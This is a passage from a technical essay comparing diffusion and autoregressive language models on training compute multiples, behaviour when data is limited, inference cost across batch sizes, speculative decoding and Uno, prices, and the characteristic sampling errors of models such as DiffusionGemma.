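This is an exact probability under that sampler, because the choice of each position depends only on tokens already revealed, so it can be compared with the autoregressive loss. Rescoring the same trained models this way lowered the multiple from 17.8 to 12.8, so more than a quarter of the apparent gap came from the scoring method.

The exact score describes the diffusion model at its slowest, when it reveals one token per step. The 12.8 therefore leaves out the quality lost when a sampler reveals several tokens at once for speed. The method also does not carry over directly to uniform noise, where accepted tokens can still change.

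The next two changes were to the models. Block diffusion lowered the multiple to 9.6 at a block size of 32, even though each training step takes roughly twice as much compute because the network processes both a clean and a damaged copy of the text. An encoder-decoder design avoids much of that extra compute by splitting the layers into an encoder, which reads the clean text, and a decoder, which repairs the damaged block. Wang and colleagues found that the decoder should get about 64% of the layers at block size 4 and 77% at block size 32.

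| Block size in tokens | Multiple, single network | Multiple, encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 | not tested |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The 7.8 for the encoder-decoder model follows from two fitted laws:

- Autoregressive: L = 40.95 × C^−0.0618
- Diffusion, block size 32: L = 47.79 × C^−0.0624

At C = 10²⁰, the diffusion law gives a loss of 2.70. The autoregressive law reaches 2.70 when

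C = (40.95 / 2.70)^(1/0.0618) ≈ 1.28 × 10¹⁹

and 10²⁰ divided by 1.28 × 10¹⁹ is 7.8. With the full 10²⁰ operations, the autoregressive model would reach a loss of 2.38. In terms of probabilities, it would give the true token about 9.3% on (geometric) average, compared with 6.7% for the diffusion model.

The gap shrinks down the table because the models become more nearly autoregressive. With blocks of 4 tokens, a text of 2,048 tokens consists of 512 blocks in a fixed left-to-right order, and diffusion decides only the order within each block. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that some left-to-right bias helps a language model learn. The multiple of 3.0 is fair for a model with very small blocks, but not for diffusion in general. They tested no model like DiffusionGemma, which has a 256-token canvas and uniform noise, but the trend suggests a multiple above 7.8 for such a model.

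A $100 million training run would cost $780 million at a multiple of 7.8. The full multiple applies only to models trained from scratch. Converting a trained autoregressive model into a diffusion model avoids most of the extra cost, and *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that starting from an autoregressive model speeds up training even for a continuous diffusion model with 3 billion parameters.

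### Loss and benchmark scores

Developers care about loss mainly because it tends to predict ability, but in the study by Wang and colleagues it did so only roughly. At 10²⁰ operations, the autoregressive model averaged 44.5% on eight benchmarks, the encoder-decoder model with 32-token blocks 41.5%, and full-text masked diffusion 40.9%. With less compute, the autoregressive model scored 40.5% at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations and 41.8% at 6 × 10¹⁹, so by this measure the multiple for the encoder-decoder model is between 1.7 and 3.3, far below 7.8. Models this small score close to chance on several of the tests, so differences of a point may be noise.

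Diffusion models compare less well with autoregressive ones at larger scale. Sahoo and colleagues trained four models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 2.1 trillion tokens each. By the six-operations rule, each training run took about 2 × 10²² operations, 200 times the largest budget in the fits. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the autoregressive model scored 73%, the uniform-noise model 53% and the masked model 51%. The autoregressive model also led on the other five benchmarks of this type.

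But after further training on grade-school mathematics, the uniform model solved 65.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 62.9% for the autoregressive model and 58.8% for the masked model. All three wrote their answers one token at a time from left to right, so the result reflects what the uniform model had learned, not any gain in speed. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that loss is a poor guide for choosing between kinds of diffusion. Their result also suggests that a model with a large compute multiple can still do well on a particular task after fine-tuning.

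### Extrapolating to a frontier budget

A round figure for training a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. That is a million times the largest compute budget used to fit the scaling laws, so small errors in the exponents could cause a large error in the multiple.

Wang and colleagues made one test beyond their fitted range, at 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The difference in loss between the autoregressive model and the encoder-decoder model with 16-token blocks was 0.262, close to the 0.257 that the laws had predicted. But all three models they tested had losses about 1.1% higher than predicted. The likely reason is that text is partly unpredictable, so no model can push the loss to zero. A law that allows for this has a floor, E:

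L = E + a × C^−α

With a shared floor of about 1.5, the law fits the five original budgets better and predicts the extra test almost exactly for the diffusion models. But floors from 1.2 to 1.8 fit nearly as well, and the choice of floor changes which kind of model improves faster. Without a floor, the diffusion exponent is slightly steeper, so the gap should close slowly as budgets grow, whereas with a floor of 1.5 the autoregressive exponent is steeper and the gap should widen.

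The table extrapolates the compute multiple to frontier scale, starting from the measured 6.3 at 10²⁰ operations and using the exponents that Wang and colleagues fitted for 16-token blocks. If the diffusion budget grows by a factor of k, the multiple changes by a factor of k^(1 − α_diffusion/α_autoregressive).

| Assumed floor | Autoregressive α | Diffusion α | Implied multiple at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
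| 0 | 0.0618 | 0.0634 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 0.101 | 0.097 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.147 | 0.131 | 28 |
| 1.8 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 73 |

The same experiments therefore fit both a gap that nearly disappears and one so large that training from scratch is hopeless. The extra test is evidence against both ends of the table, because the predicted losses are too low with a floor of 0 and too high with a floor of 1.8. Even the middle rows differ by a factor of more than two, and they assume that both kinds of model have the same floor. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their exponents as valid only within the range they measured. They also used one random seed, one learning rate and one batch size throughout, and poorly tuned settings can distort a scaling law.

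Von Rütte and colleagues tuned these settings more carefully and tested whether the type of noise matters in 510 training runs. They compared five types: pure masks, three mixtures, and pure random tokens (uniform noise). The loss fell slightly faster with more uniform noise, with an exponent of 0.0496 for masks and 0.0522 for random tokens. They then trained larger models to check this. The gap between the two types shrank from 3.2% at 10¹⁸ operations to 1.7% at 10²¹, and a 10-billion-parameter uniform model trained with 10²² operations landed close to its predicted loss.

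That is the best evidence that such laws extrapolate at all, since the large runs used up to 50 times the compute of the runs used to fit them. If the two exponents held, uniform noise would catch up with masking at around 10²⁴ operations, which is within reach of a frontier developer. But the comparison uses upper bounds that may be loose to different degrees. Results also differ more between studies than between the two types of noise. For the loss of masked diffusion alone, von Rütte and colleagues found an exponent of 0.0496, while Wang and colleagues found 0.0623 with the same kind of scoring.

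It is much less clear whether uniform diffusion also scales better than autoregression. The 10-billion model's loss falls on the trend line of DeepSeek, a family of autoregressive models, and von Rütte and colleagues see potential for diffusion to overtake autoregression at very large scales. But the diffusion and autoregressive models used different datasets and vocabularies. Von Rütte and colleagues also note that their scores aren't directly comparable with autoregressive ones, because in some of their examples the model received part of the text undamaged. The match is therefore weak evidence of parity. For a forecast, it is safer to treat the multiple at frontier scale as unknown, with no good reason to expect it to fall to 1.

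### Repeating the same text

The multiples so far apply to developers who never run out of fresh text. Prabhudesai and colleagues studied the case where text is limited, training 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models on only 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes over the same text.

After a single pass over 100 million tokens, diffusion was far behind autoregression, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes. With further training it began to overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting new text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no overfitting. Each pass masks different tokens, so the network rarely trains on the same masked text twice.

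To measure the value of repetition, the researchers used a formula that converts E passes over U tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

R is a fitted constant that sets how many repeats are useful. It is about 513 for diffusion models and 32 for autoregressive ones, though a table in the same paper lists 494 and 31. By this formula, 100 passes over the same text are equivalent to about 91 passes over fresh text for a diffusion model and about 31 for an autoregressive one. The first four passes are nearly as good as fresh text for both.

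The autoregressive constant is less reliable than the diffusion one. In the formula, repeating text can stop helping but can never hurt, whereas real autoregressive models get worse when they overfit. The fitted formula explained 98% of the variation in loss for the diffusion models but only 76% for the autoregressive models.

Since autoregressive models learn faster at first and diffusion models keep learning for longer, the two loss curves cross. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a law for the compute at which this happens:

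C ≈ 192 × U^2.174

With 100 million tokens of training text, diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones at about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the amount of text multiplies that threshold by about 4.5. A diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters, trained for 130 passes over 500 million tokens, scored 79% on a set of science questions, compared with 68% for the best autoregressive model. It scored 22% on predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 15%. It was slightly behind on two other tests.

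Ni, Liu and colleagues reported a similar crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) accepts that diffusion models gain more from repeated data in these comparisons, but disputes the explanation.

### Better-regularised autoregressive models

Developers have other ways to stop a model from memorising its training text, called regularisation. One is weight decay, which keeps pulling the network's weights towards zero during training. Both crossover studies used a mild weight decay of 0.1 for autoregressive and diffusion models alike. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that this was far too little for an autoregressive model that reads the same text dozens of times.

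They first reproduced the earlier result with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, and then repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay.

| | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead disappeared, and the results were also close at 140 and 664 million parameters. The autoregressive model's 0.06 lead in the second row probably means little, because the diffusion loss is an upper bound. In the study by Wang and colleagues, exact scoring lowered the loss of the best full-text masked models by about 0.05 to 0.06, so an exact comparison here might well end in a tie. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay for the autoregressive models and reused that value for diffusion, so diffusion may have some room to improve.

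A second reply is to give autoregressive models some of diffusion's variety. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* attributes diffusion's advantage to the random removal of input tokens, and reports that autoregressive models with similar randomness and weight decay do as well or better. Xu and colleagues added a second training task in which the model predicts the next token from partly masked text. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model already trained with strong weight decay, adding this task lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the technique helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It requires a second pass through the network during training but does not change how the finished model generates text.

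Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a wider range of augmentations on a 150-million-parameter model trained on 75 million tokens. Plain autoregressive training reached its best loss, 4.015, after 16 passes over the data. Masking 15% of the input lowered the best loss to 3.910, and replacing 15% with random tokens lowered it to 3.841. The best combination, which used a few random tokens, some reversed text and occasional training to predict a token further ahead, reached 3.805.

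Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried masking, but it didn't help their autoregressive models. They blocked attention to the chosen tokens instead of replacing them, and kept the mild weight decay, which may explain the difference. Training on the same text in several shuffled orders did help, and with 16 orders an autoregressive model came close to the diffusion result. The two groups disagree about which kind of variety matters, but both found that an autoregressive network can gain much of diffusion's resistance to overfitting.

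### If text runs short

Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that public human-written text may run out by 2028. They recommend autoregressive models when compute is the bottleneck and diffusion models when data is. Their crossover law suggests that compute would long remain the bottleneck for general-purpose frontier models.

At the assumed frontier budget of 10²⁶ operations, the law predicts that diffusion would outperform autoregression only if a developer had less than about 80 billion unique tokens of text. Developers who ran out of new text would still have far more than that. With the 2.3 trillion tokens that LLaDA trained on, the crossover would be at about 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations, more than a thousand times the assumed budget. The exact figures deserve little weight because they are extrapolated from experiments with at most 500 million tokens. But the law would have to be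 wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion, and stronger regularisation of the autoregressive models would further increase the compute diffusion needs to overtake them.

A frontier developer short of text would also have cheaper options than switching to diffusion. It could repeat its data a few times with little loss, increase the weight decay and add a masked training task, while keeping its existing software for running autoregressive models. A shortage of text therefore only slightly raises the chance that diffusion models replace autoregressive ones at the frontier.

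The case for diffusion is better in fields where data is scarce from the start, such as robotics and healthcare, the examples given by Prabhudesai and colleagues. A developer there could plausibly have far more compute than one pass over the data can use. Uniform noise may have a further advantage there. In the fits by von Rütte and colleagues, the best way to spend a growing compute budget with uniform noise is to put more into parameters and less into new text than with masks. Nobody has yet compared a well-regularised autoregressive model with a well-regularised uniform diffusion model on the same scarce data.

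## Comparing the cost of running the models

Developers pay to train a model once but pay to run it on every request, so a diffusion model that costs several times more to train could still be worthwhile if it is cheaper to run. Whether it is cheaper depends mostly on how many requests a server handles at once. With one request, a diffusion model does its extra computation on parts of the chip that would otherwise be idle. On a busy server no parts are idle, so the extra computation costs money.

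### Why one token at a time leaves a chip idle

A graphics processor keeps a model's weights in memory and moves them to its arithmetic units in every forward pass. In the common 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes, and each token needs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. An autoregressive model serving one user therefore does about one operation for every byte it moves, a ratio called arithmetic intensity. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA processor, can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, according to Wang and colleagues, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is unused.

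Engineers describe this with the roofline model:

operations per second = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

An H100 is memory-bound below about 300 operations per byte and compute-bound above that. A memory-bound model can do many more operations in a pass with little extra delay, which is why *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) warns that counting operations alone can mislead.

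The usual way to raise the intensity is batching, in which the server processes one token for each of several users while the weights pass through. *CDLM* (2025) calculates that the intensity of an autoregressive model rises from 1.0 with one request to 2.0, 4.0 and 7.8 with two, four and eight. A block diffusion model gets the same effect from a single request because each pass covers a whole block:

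arithmetic intensity ≈ batch size × block size

By this rule, an H100 reaches its limit at about 300 simultaneous requests for an autoregressive model, 19 for a diffusion model with 16-token blocks, and 9 for one with 32-token blocks. *CDLM* puts the two diffusion limits at about 16 and 8. A dense model with a 256-token canvas would nearly reach the limit with one request. Beyond the limit, every extra position in a pass adds time.

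### A worked example with DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma refines a canvas of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, then uses one more pass to add the finished canvas to its cache. Dividing 256 by 13 gives 19.7 tokens per forward pass, which is close to the reported average of 19.74.

DiffusionGemma processes all 256 positions on every pass, so it does about 12 times as much computation per finished token as its autoregressive parent, or 13 times with the caching pass. The parent uses 3.85 billion weights and about 7.7 billion operations per token. DiffusionGemma needs about 100 billion operations per finished token, including the caching pass.

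It also reads more weights per pass. The parent is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for a given token, but 256 different tokens together use most of the experts. If a canvas used all of them, each pass would read 25.2 billion weights, 6.5 times as many as the parent reads. With 19.7 tokens per pass, the model would be only about 3 times as fast as the parent.

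The reported speed-up is much larger. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives 1,456 tokens per second for DiffusionGemma and 204 for its parent on one H100 with 8-bit weights, a factor of 7.1. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Basis for the time of a diffusion pass | Time relative to an autoregressive pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 25.2 billion weights | 6.5 | 3.0 |
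| Reads 84 of 128 experts, the measured average | about 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Measured time on the processor | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Measured time including other software work | 2.8 | 7.1 |

The first two rows assume that all the time goes to reading weights, which is far from true for the parent. At one byte per weight, an H100 could read 3.85 billion weights in just over a millisecond, but the parent's pass takes about 4 milliseconds. Each pass of either model also needs about a millisecond of other work, such as turning token numbers back into text. The parent has this overhead on every token, while DiffusionGemma has it once per 20 tokens. Better software for single autoregressive requests could therefore reduce the factor of 7.1 without changing either model.

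Splitting tokens among experts is also why one DiffusionGemma request doesn't fill the chip. Sending 256 tokens to 8 experts each makes 2,048 assignments, or about 24 tokens for each of the 84 experts in use, far fewer than the 300 needed to fill one. Filling all the experts would take roughly 19 canvases at once. In Google's measurements, the autoregressive model overtook DiffusionGemma in total tokens per second at around 32 simultaneous requests. Google had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma's software for batches larger than one, so the crossover may come at a higher number.

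### Who gains and who may lose

The gains are clearest for people who have a processor to themselves, such as a programmer running a model on a workstation. Phones and laptops also serve one user at a time, but many have less arithmetic capacity for each byte of bandwidth than an H100, so a single large canvas could use all of that capacity. Twelve times the computation would also drain the battery, and all 25.2 billion weights still have to fit in memory.

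Generating 1,500 tokens per second is of limited use to voice assistants, because people listen much more slowly than that. DiffusionGemma also has to finish a canvas before it can release any of it, which takes about 160 milliseconds with twelve passes. In that time, its parent model would have generated about 33 tokens, enough to start speaking. Faster generation helps when the assistant has to reason or call other software before it answers. It also helps agents, which work through a task in many steps, because each step has to wait for the previous one.

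Companies that serve many users from each processor may be worse off with diffusion. Their batches already keep the arithmetic units busy, so most of the extra computation would reduce their output. They could use diffusion when demand is low and switch to autoregressive writing when it is high, which DiffusionGemma's weights allow. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, recommend much the same for NVIDIA's model. They find that drafting by diffusion and checking autoregressively works best with few simultaneous requests, while plain autoregressive writing remains well suited to many.

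### The reply from speculative decoding

Autoregressive models can also use idle arithmetic capacity. In speculative decoding, a drafter proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, which takes little more time than writing one token when the chip is memory-bound. If the drafter gives a token probability q and the main model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q. These rules keep the output distribution exactly the same as the main model's.

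Suppose the drafter gives "noon" 60% and "nine" 40%, while the main model gives them 45% and 55%. The software always accepts a drafted "nine", but accepts a drafted "noon" three times in four, which lowers "noon" to 45%. It replaces each rejected "noon" with "nine", which raises "nine" from 40% to 55%. Both words end up with exactly the main model's probabilities.

The drafter in this example is right often enough for the software to accept 85% of its tokens. If the acceptance rate is a at every position, and the drafter proposes B tokens, the expected output of one round is

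1 + a + a² + … + a^B

tokens, according to the simple model in *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs*. With eight drafted tokens, this gives 3.2 tokens at an acceptance rate of 70% and 6.1 at 90%. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* likewise puts good speculative decoding at 3 to 6 tokens per pass. Dividing by the time for drafting and checking gives the speed.

DiffusionGemma still produces far more tokens per pass, at 20, but each pass takes longer. Google also compared it with a fairly weak drafter. Gemma 4's own multi-token-prediction drafter raised the parent model's speed from 204 to only 303 tokens per second, which leaves DiffusionGemma 4.8 times as fast. If a drafter matched the 4.3-fold gain that LMSYS measured on Qwen 3.5, the parent model would write about 880 tokens per second and DiffusionGemma's lead would shrink to 1.7 times. Nobody has reported such a gain for this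 model, and mixture-of-experts models are harder to speed up this way because the drafted tokens activate extra experts.

Drafting also becomes less useful as a server gets busier, because checking tokens that are then rejected wastes computation. *Wavefront* (2026) tested drafts of 3 to 15 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with 32 simultaneous requests, and 7 tokens gave the highest throughput for every drafter. *ForeSpark* (2026) found that under heavy load, drafters limited to 15 tokens had lower total throughput than the same drafters limited to 7. The ForeSpark system adjusts the draft length to the load, which a diffusion model with a fixed canvas can't easily do.

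Drafters are still improving, so a diffusion model that beats those of mid-2026 may not beat those of 2027. *DMTP* (2026), which improves the first token of each draft, reports 11–23% more throughput than DFlash on code and mathematics, with limits of 2 to 32 requests at a time.

### Uno

Uno builds diffusion drafting into the autoregressive model itself. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduced it as a "diffusion-augmented" model. Each layer keeps its autoregressive weights and gains a small set of weights for drafting.

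One round of writing takes two passes:

1. The software appends random tokens to the text, and the network denoises them all in a single step. The extra weights are active only at the random positions. The first new token comes from the original weights alone, so it needs no checking.
2. The network runs again without the extra weights and checks the remaining tokens by the acceptance rule above.

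Even if the second pass rejects the first token it checks, the round still produces two tokens in two passes, the same rate as ordinary autoregressive generation. With blocks of four, the maximum is 2.5 tokens per pass, and the 8-billion-parameter Uno averaged about 1.8. Uno counts as a drafting aid because its output follows the autoregressive model's distribution exactly.

Adding the drafting weights takes little compute. Sahoo and colleagues trained them in about 60 hours on 64 processors, using 7 billion tokens, compared with roughly 23 trillion for the autoregressive weights. They also added drafting weights to an existing Qwen model without access to its original training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-source model family that includes a Uno version.

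The main speed-ups are below the advertised "up to 3×". The 8-billion-parameter Uno was about 2.2 times as fast as its autoregressive base with one request and 1.5 times as fast with 64 simultaneous requests, the most the base model could handle on one processor. The Qwen version was 2.5 times as fast with one request and 1.6 times as fast under full load. Older drafters such as DFlash provide much of the same gain. Under full load, the Qwen version produced 5,733 tokens per second, 7% more than the 5,351 produced by the same model with DFlash.

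Uno is much slower than DiffusionGemma for a single user. It matters more for large servers, where its 1.5x speedup at the largest batch size removes the strongest commercial reason to accept a different output distribution.

### Measurements across batch sizes

Many of the most impressive speeds for diffusion models come from tests that run one request at a time. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice, and also says that researchers often mix gains from a new method with gains from better software and report speed in ways that hide the computation behind it.

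Peng and colleagues ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same processor and software. With default settings, the autoregressive Llama 3.1 was faster than both diffusion models at every batch size. LLaDA, which processes the whole text in every pass, gained almost nothing from larger batches, as one would expect if a single request already uses the chip's full computing capacity. Letting the block diffusion model accept several high-confidence tokens per pass raised its speed on a single request from 46 to as much as 142 tokens per second, faster than Llama. It stayed ahead only up to a batch size of four with short prompts and two with long ones.

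These models are now old, and the test used a general research library instead of software built for serving. DiffusionGemma's crossover at around 32 requests suggests that newer models keep their lead at higher numbers of requests, helped by more tokens per pass and the mixture-of-experts design. The practice that Peng and colleagues criticised has continued. *上海交大邓志杰：扩散语言模型，怎样才能又快又好* (张, 2026) reports a talk in which Deng Zhijie of Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented several diffusion systems. One generated 746 tokens per second on two H100s and another up to 1,353 on two H20s, both with one request. Deng did stress that the number of tokens per pass means little without the time each pass takes.

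Sahoo and colleagues measured four systems on one H200 processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 8,192. The table adds a cost per million tokens, assuming the processor rents for $3 an hour.

| | Tokens/s, one request | Cost | Tokens/s, largest load | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive base of Uno, 8B | 176 | $4.73 | 3,577 | $0.23 |
| Uno, 8B | 383 | $2.18 | 5,255 | $0.16 |
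| Nemotron Diffusion, 14B, self-speculative mode | 290 | $2.87 | 2,794 | $0.30 |
| DiffusionGemma, 26B | 836 | $1.00 | 1,136 | $0.73 |

DiffusionGemma is the cheapest with one request and the most expensive under full load. Going from one request to full load raised the autoregressive model's throughput 20-fold, but DiffusionGemma's only 1.4-fold. The models differ in size and design, so the table can't isolate the effect of diffusion. Uno's developers also ran the tests themselves. Still, the pattern matches the roofline model's prediction and Google's own finding that the advantage disappears as the load grows.

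Software and settings can affect speed as much as the choice of model. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists 49 tokens per second for the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron Diffusion in its diffusion mode on an H100, a sixth of the speed in the table. Fu and colleagues, who developed Nemotron Diffusion, report that the 8-billion-parameter version reached 4 times the throughput of a Qwen model of the same size on a processor newer than the H100. They also estimate that a perfect sampler could accept 76.5% more tokens per pass than their self-speculative mode, but they don't know how to build one.

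Real servers operate between the two extremes in the table. A company that promises quick answers can't fill every batch, because each user's text is generated more slowly as the batch grows. Sahoo and colleagues argue that agents increase the load, since even one user's task can start several agents and retries in parallel. That is plausible for companies running their own agents, but less so for a person running a single coding assistant on a private machine.

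### Prices

Inception priced Mercury 2 well below its fast autoregressive rivals at launch, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. The last column shows the price of an agent step that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000.

| | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Example step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.009 |
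| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $0.025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.045 |

Mercury 2 costs a quarter as much as Gemini 3 Flash per output token but half as much per input token, so its price advantage shrinks when prompts are long and answers are short. Its speed advantage shrinks too, because every kind of model has to process the prompt before it can generate an answer.

Prices are weak evidence about costs. A start-up may sell below cost to win customers, while a large company may charge well above cost, and Inception hasn't published the size of Mercury 2. The models also differ in ability, with Gemini 3 Flash ahead on most of the launch benchmarks, and Google and Anthropic have released newer models since. The launch prices therefore show only that a company could offer a diffusion model at a low price.

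Inception reported that Mercury 2 generates 1,009 tokens per second and takes an average of 1.7 seconds to complete an answer, compared with 14.4 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when reasoning. Outside measurements of its speed are lower. Google measured about 600 tokens per second through a public service with Mercury 2 set to high reasoning effort, and the Artificial Analysis tracker showed 769 on 30 August 2026. Even the lowest figure is about twice the 303 that Google measured for Gemma 4 with its drafter, but Mercury 2 runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, which are newer and faster than the H100 Google used for Gemma 4.

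### Long reasoning and reinforcement learning

Models that reason before they answer spend most of their time writing, so generation speed matters more for them. Over seven benchmarks, DiffusionGemma wrote an average of 4,001 tokens per answer, which takes 2.7 seconds at its average speed. Gemma 4 with its drafter wrote 7,207 tokens, which takes 24 seconds. Faster writing accounts for a factor of about 5 in this roughly ninefold difference in time, and shorter answers account for the remaining factor of 1.8. DiffusionGemma also scored lower, so its shorter answers are not purely an advantage.

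Diffusion could also have an advantage on busy servers when texts are long. All requests in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own key-value cache, which grows with the text, so adding requests doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity of attention. By Peng and colleagues' formulas, an autoregressive model with very long texts stays memory-bound at any batch size, while block diffusion does more computation per cache read. Google makes the same argument for DiffusionGemma, which reads the cache once for about 20 finished tokens. Google adds that the arithmetic capacity of new chips is growing faster than their bandwidth, which favours methods that do more computation to reduce memory traffic.

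Google didn't test this under realistic traffic. The closest evidence is a comparison by Sahoo and colleagues, in which texts grew to about 9,000 tokens. Under full load, DiffusionGemma still produced less than a third as much text as Uno's autoregressive base. Agents often work with much longer texts, so the question remains open. Speculative decoding provides part of the same benefit because it also checks several tokens for each read of the cache.

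Reinforcement learning also adds heavily to generation costs, because the model has to write many attempted solutions, called rollouts. Sahoo and colleagues used nearly 29 billion tokens of rollouts to train one version of Uno for mathematics. Developers generate rollouts in large batches because nobody is waiting for any single answer, and large batches are a poor fit for a diffusion model that is fast only at low loads. Diffusion would regain its advantage towards the end of a batch, when only the longest solutions are still running.

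Uno avoids the problem by speeding up rollouts while training only the autoregressive weights. This made training up to 40% faster overall, mainly for mathematics and code. A gain of that size is plausible, because if rollouts take up 80% of training time and become 1.5 times as fast, training overall becomes about 1.36 times as fast. Versions that learned to use tools or search the web gained less, because much of their training time was spent waiting for other software.

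The drafts got only slightly worse as training changed the model they were meant to imitate. Tokens per pass fell from 2.25 to 2.10, even though Sahoo and colleagues never updated the drafting weights. A frontier developer can therefore use diffusion to cut the cost of its most expensive generation work and still release an ordinary autoregressive model.

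## What the released diffusion models can and cannot do

Diffusion language models are fast because they choose many tokens in each pass, which also causes their most characteristic mistakes. No released diffusion model matches the best autoregressive models. The newest commercial one, Inception's Mercury 3, competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's small, fast models.

### Words that have to agree

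Suppose a two-word answer should be "blue moon" half the time and "red sunset" the other half. A network that predicts both positions in one pass can correctly give "blue" and "red" equal probability in the first position, and "moon" and "sunset" equal probability in the second. But the sampler draws the two words independently, so all four combinations are equally likely, and half the time the output is "blue sunset" or "red moon". An autoregressive model draws the first word before predicting the second, so if it draws "blue", it then gives "moon" a probability of 100%.

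More training can't remove this error, because the predictions are already correct. What the sampler lacks is the link between the words, which statisticians measure as mutual information:

I = Σ p(a, b) × log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Each correct pair has a probability of 1/2, but drawing the two words independently gives it 1/4, so their mutual information I is log 2, or about 0.69. The sampler can't calculate I because the network predicts each position separately. It can calculate the entropy of each prediction, and I is never larger than the smaller of the two entropies.

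DiffusionGemma's rule of accepting tokens up to a total entropy of 0.1 relies on this. The total leaves out the least certain accepted token, so the sampler can always accept at least one. In the example both entropies are 0.69, so the sampler accepts only one word, say "blue", and puts a random token in the other position. This avoids the error but requires an extra pass, in which "blue" is already in place and the network can predict "moon" with confidence.

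The rule limits the error but doesn't eliminate it. If "blue moon" were right 98% of the time, each word would have an entropy just under 0.1. The sampler would accept both at once, and the two words would clash about 4% of the time. DiffusionGemma also sharpens its predictions, more strongly as denoising goes on. By the twelfth step, odds of 49 to 1 become about 240 to 1. This makes clashes rarer, but it also makes the model write "red sunset" less often than it should. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman warns that comparisons between diffusion models can mislead because reducing variety can make a model look better than it is.

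Developers have several other ways to reduce the error:

- More steps mean fewer tokens per step. Google found that an early version of DiffusionGemma kept improving up to 192 steps per canvas, when it was writing roughly one token at a time in an order of its own choosing.
- Smaller blocks cap the number of tokens that a sampler can choose together. Neighbouring words in the same block can still clash.
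- Uniform noise lets the model replace one half of "red moon" in a later step.
- Self-conditioning preserves a record that a position leaned towards "moon" after the sampler has overwritten it with noise.

Self-conditioning can't link two words within a step, because predicting "half blue, half red" for one word and "half moon, half sunset" for another doesn't show which words belong together. Dieleman nevertheless reports that it greatly improves continuous diffusion models. He says the reason is still unclear and that self-conditioning probably distorts the model's distribution in ways that are hard to understand. He also describes a newer hybrid, Posterior Refinement, which runs a short continuous diffusion process inside each masked step so that tokens revealed together can be consistent with each other.

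### Problems that have to be solved in order

Diffusion models gain the least speed when each token depends on the result just before it. If each number in a list of 100 is calculated from the previous one, the network can do a few of these calculations in one pass, but not all 100. Each pass therefore extends the correct part of the list by a few entries, while the later ones stay uncertain. A careful sampler leaves uncertain entries for later passes, so the number of tokens per pass falls towards the autoregressive rate, although every pass still processes the whole canvas. If DiffusionGemma settled only one entry per pass, the second half of the list would still be guesses when it reached its limit of 48 passes.

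The model's measured behaviour fits this explanation only loosely. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it finished 23 tokens per pass on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and 15 on Codeforces, which contains competition programming problems. Harder problems aren't always more sequential, so this is indirect evidence. When Google asked it to extract data into a fixed format or correct code, tasks where much of the output is predictable or copied from the prompt, it finished in two or three passes.

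Diffusion has an advantage when early words depend on later ones. Google asked DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the working. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but moved to −15 and settled on −25 within five passes, because it was developing the working on the same canvas. Google switched off both models' reasoning modes for this test. With reasoning on, an autoregressive model can do the working before it answers, so it has much less need to look ahead.

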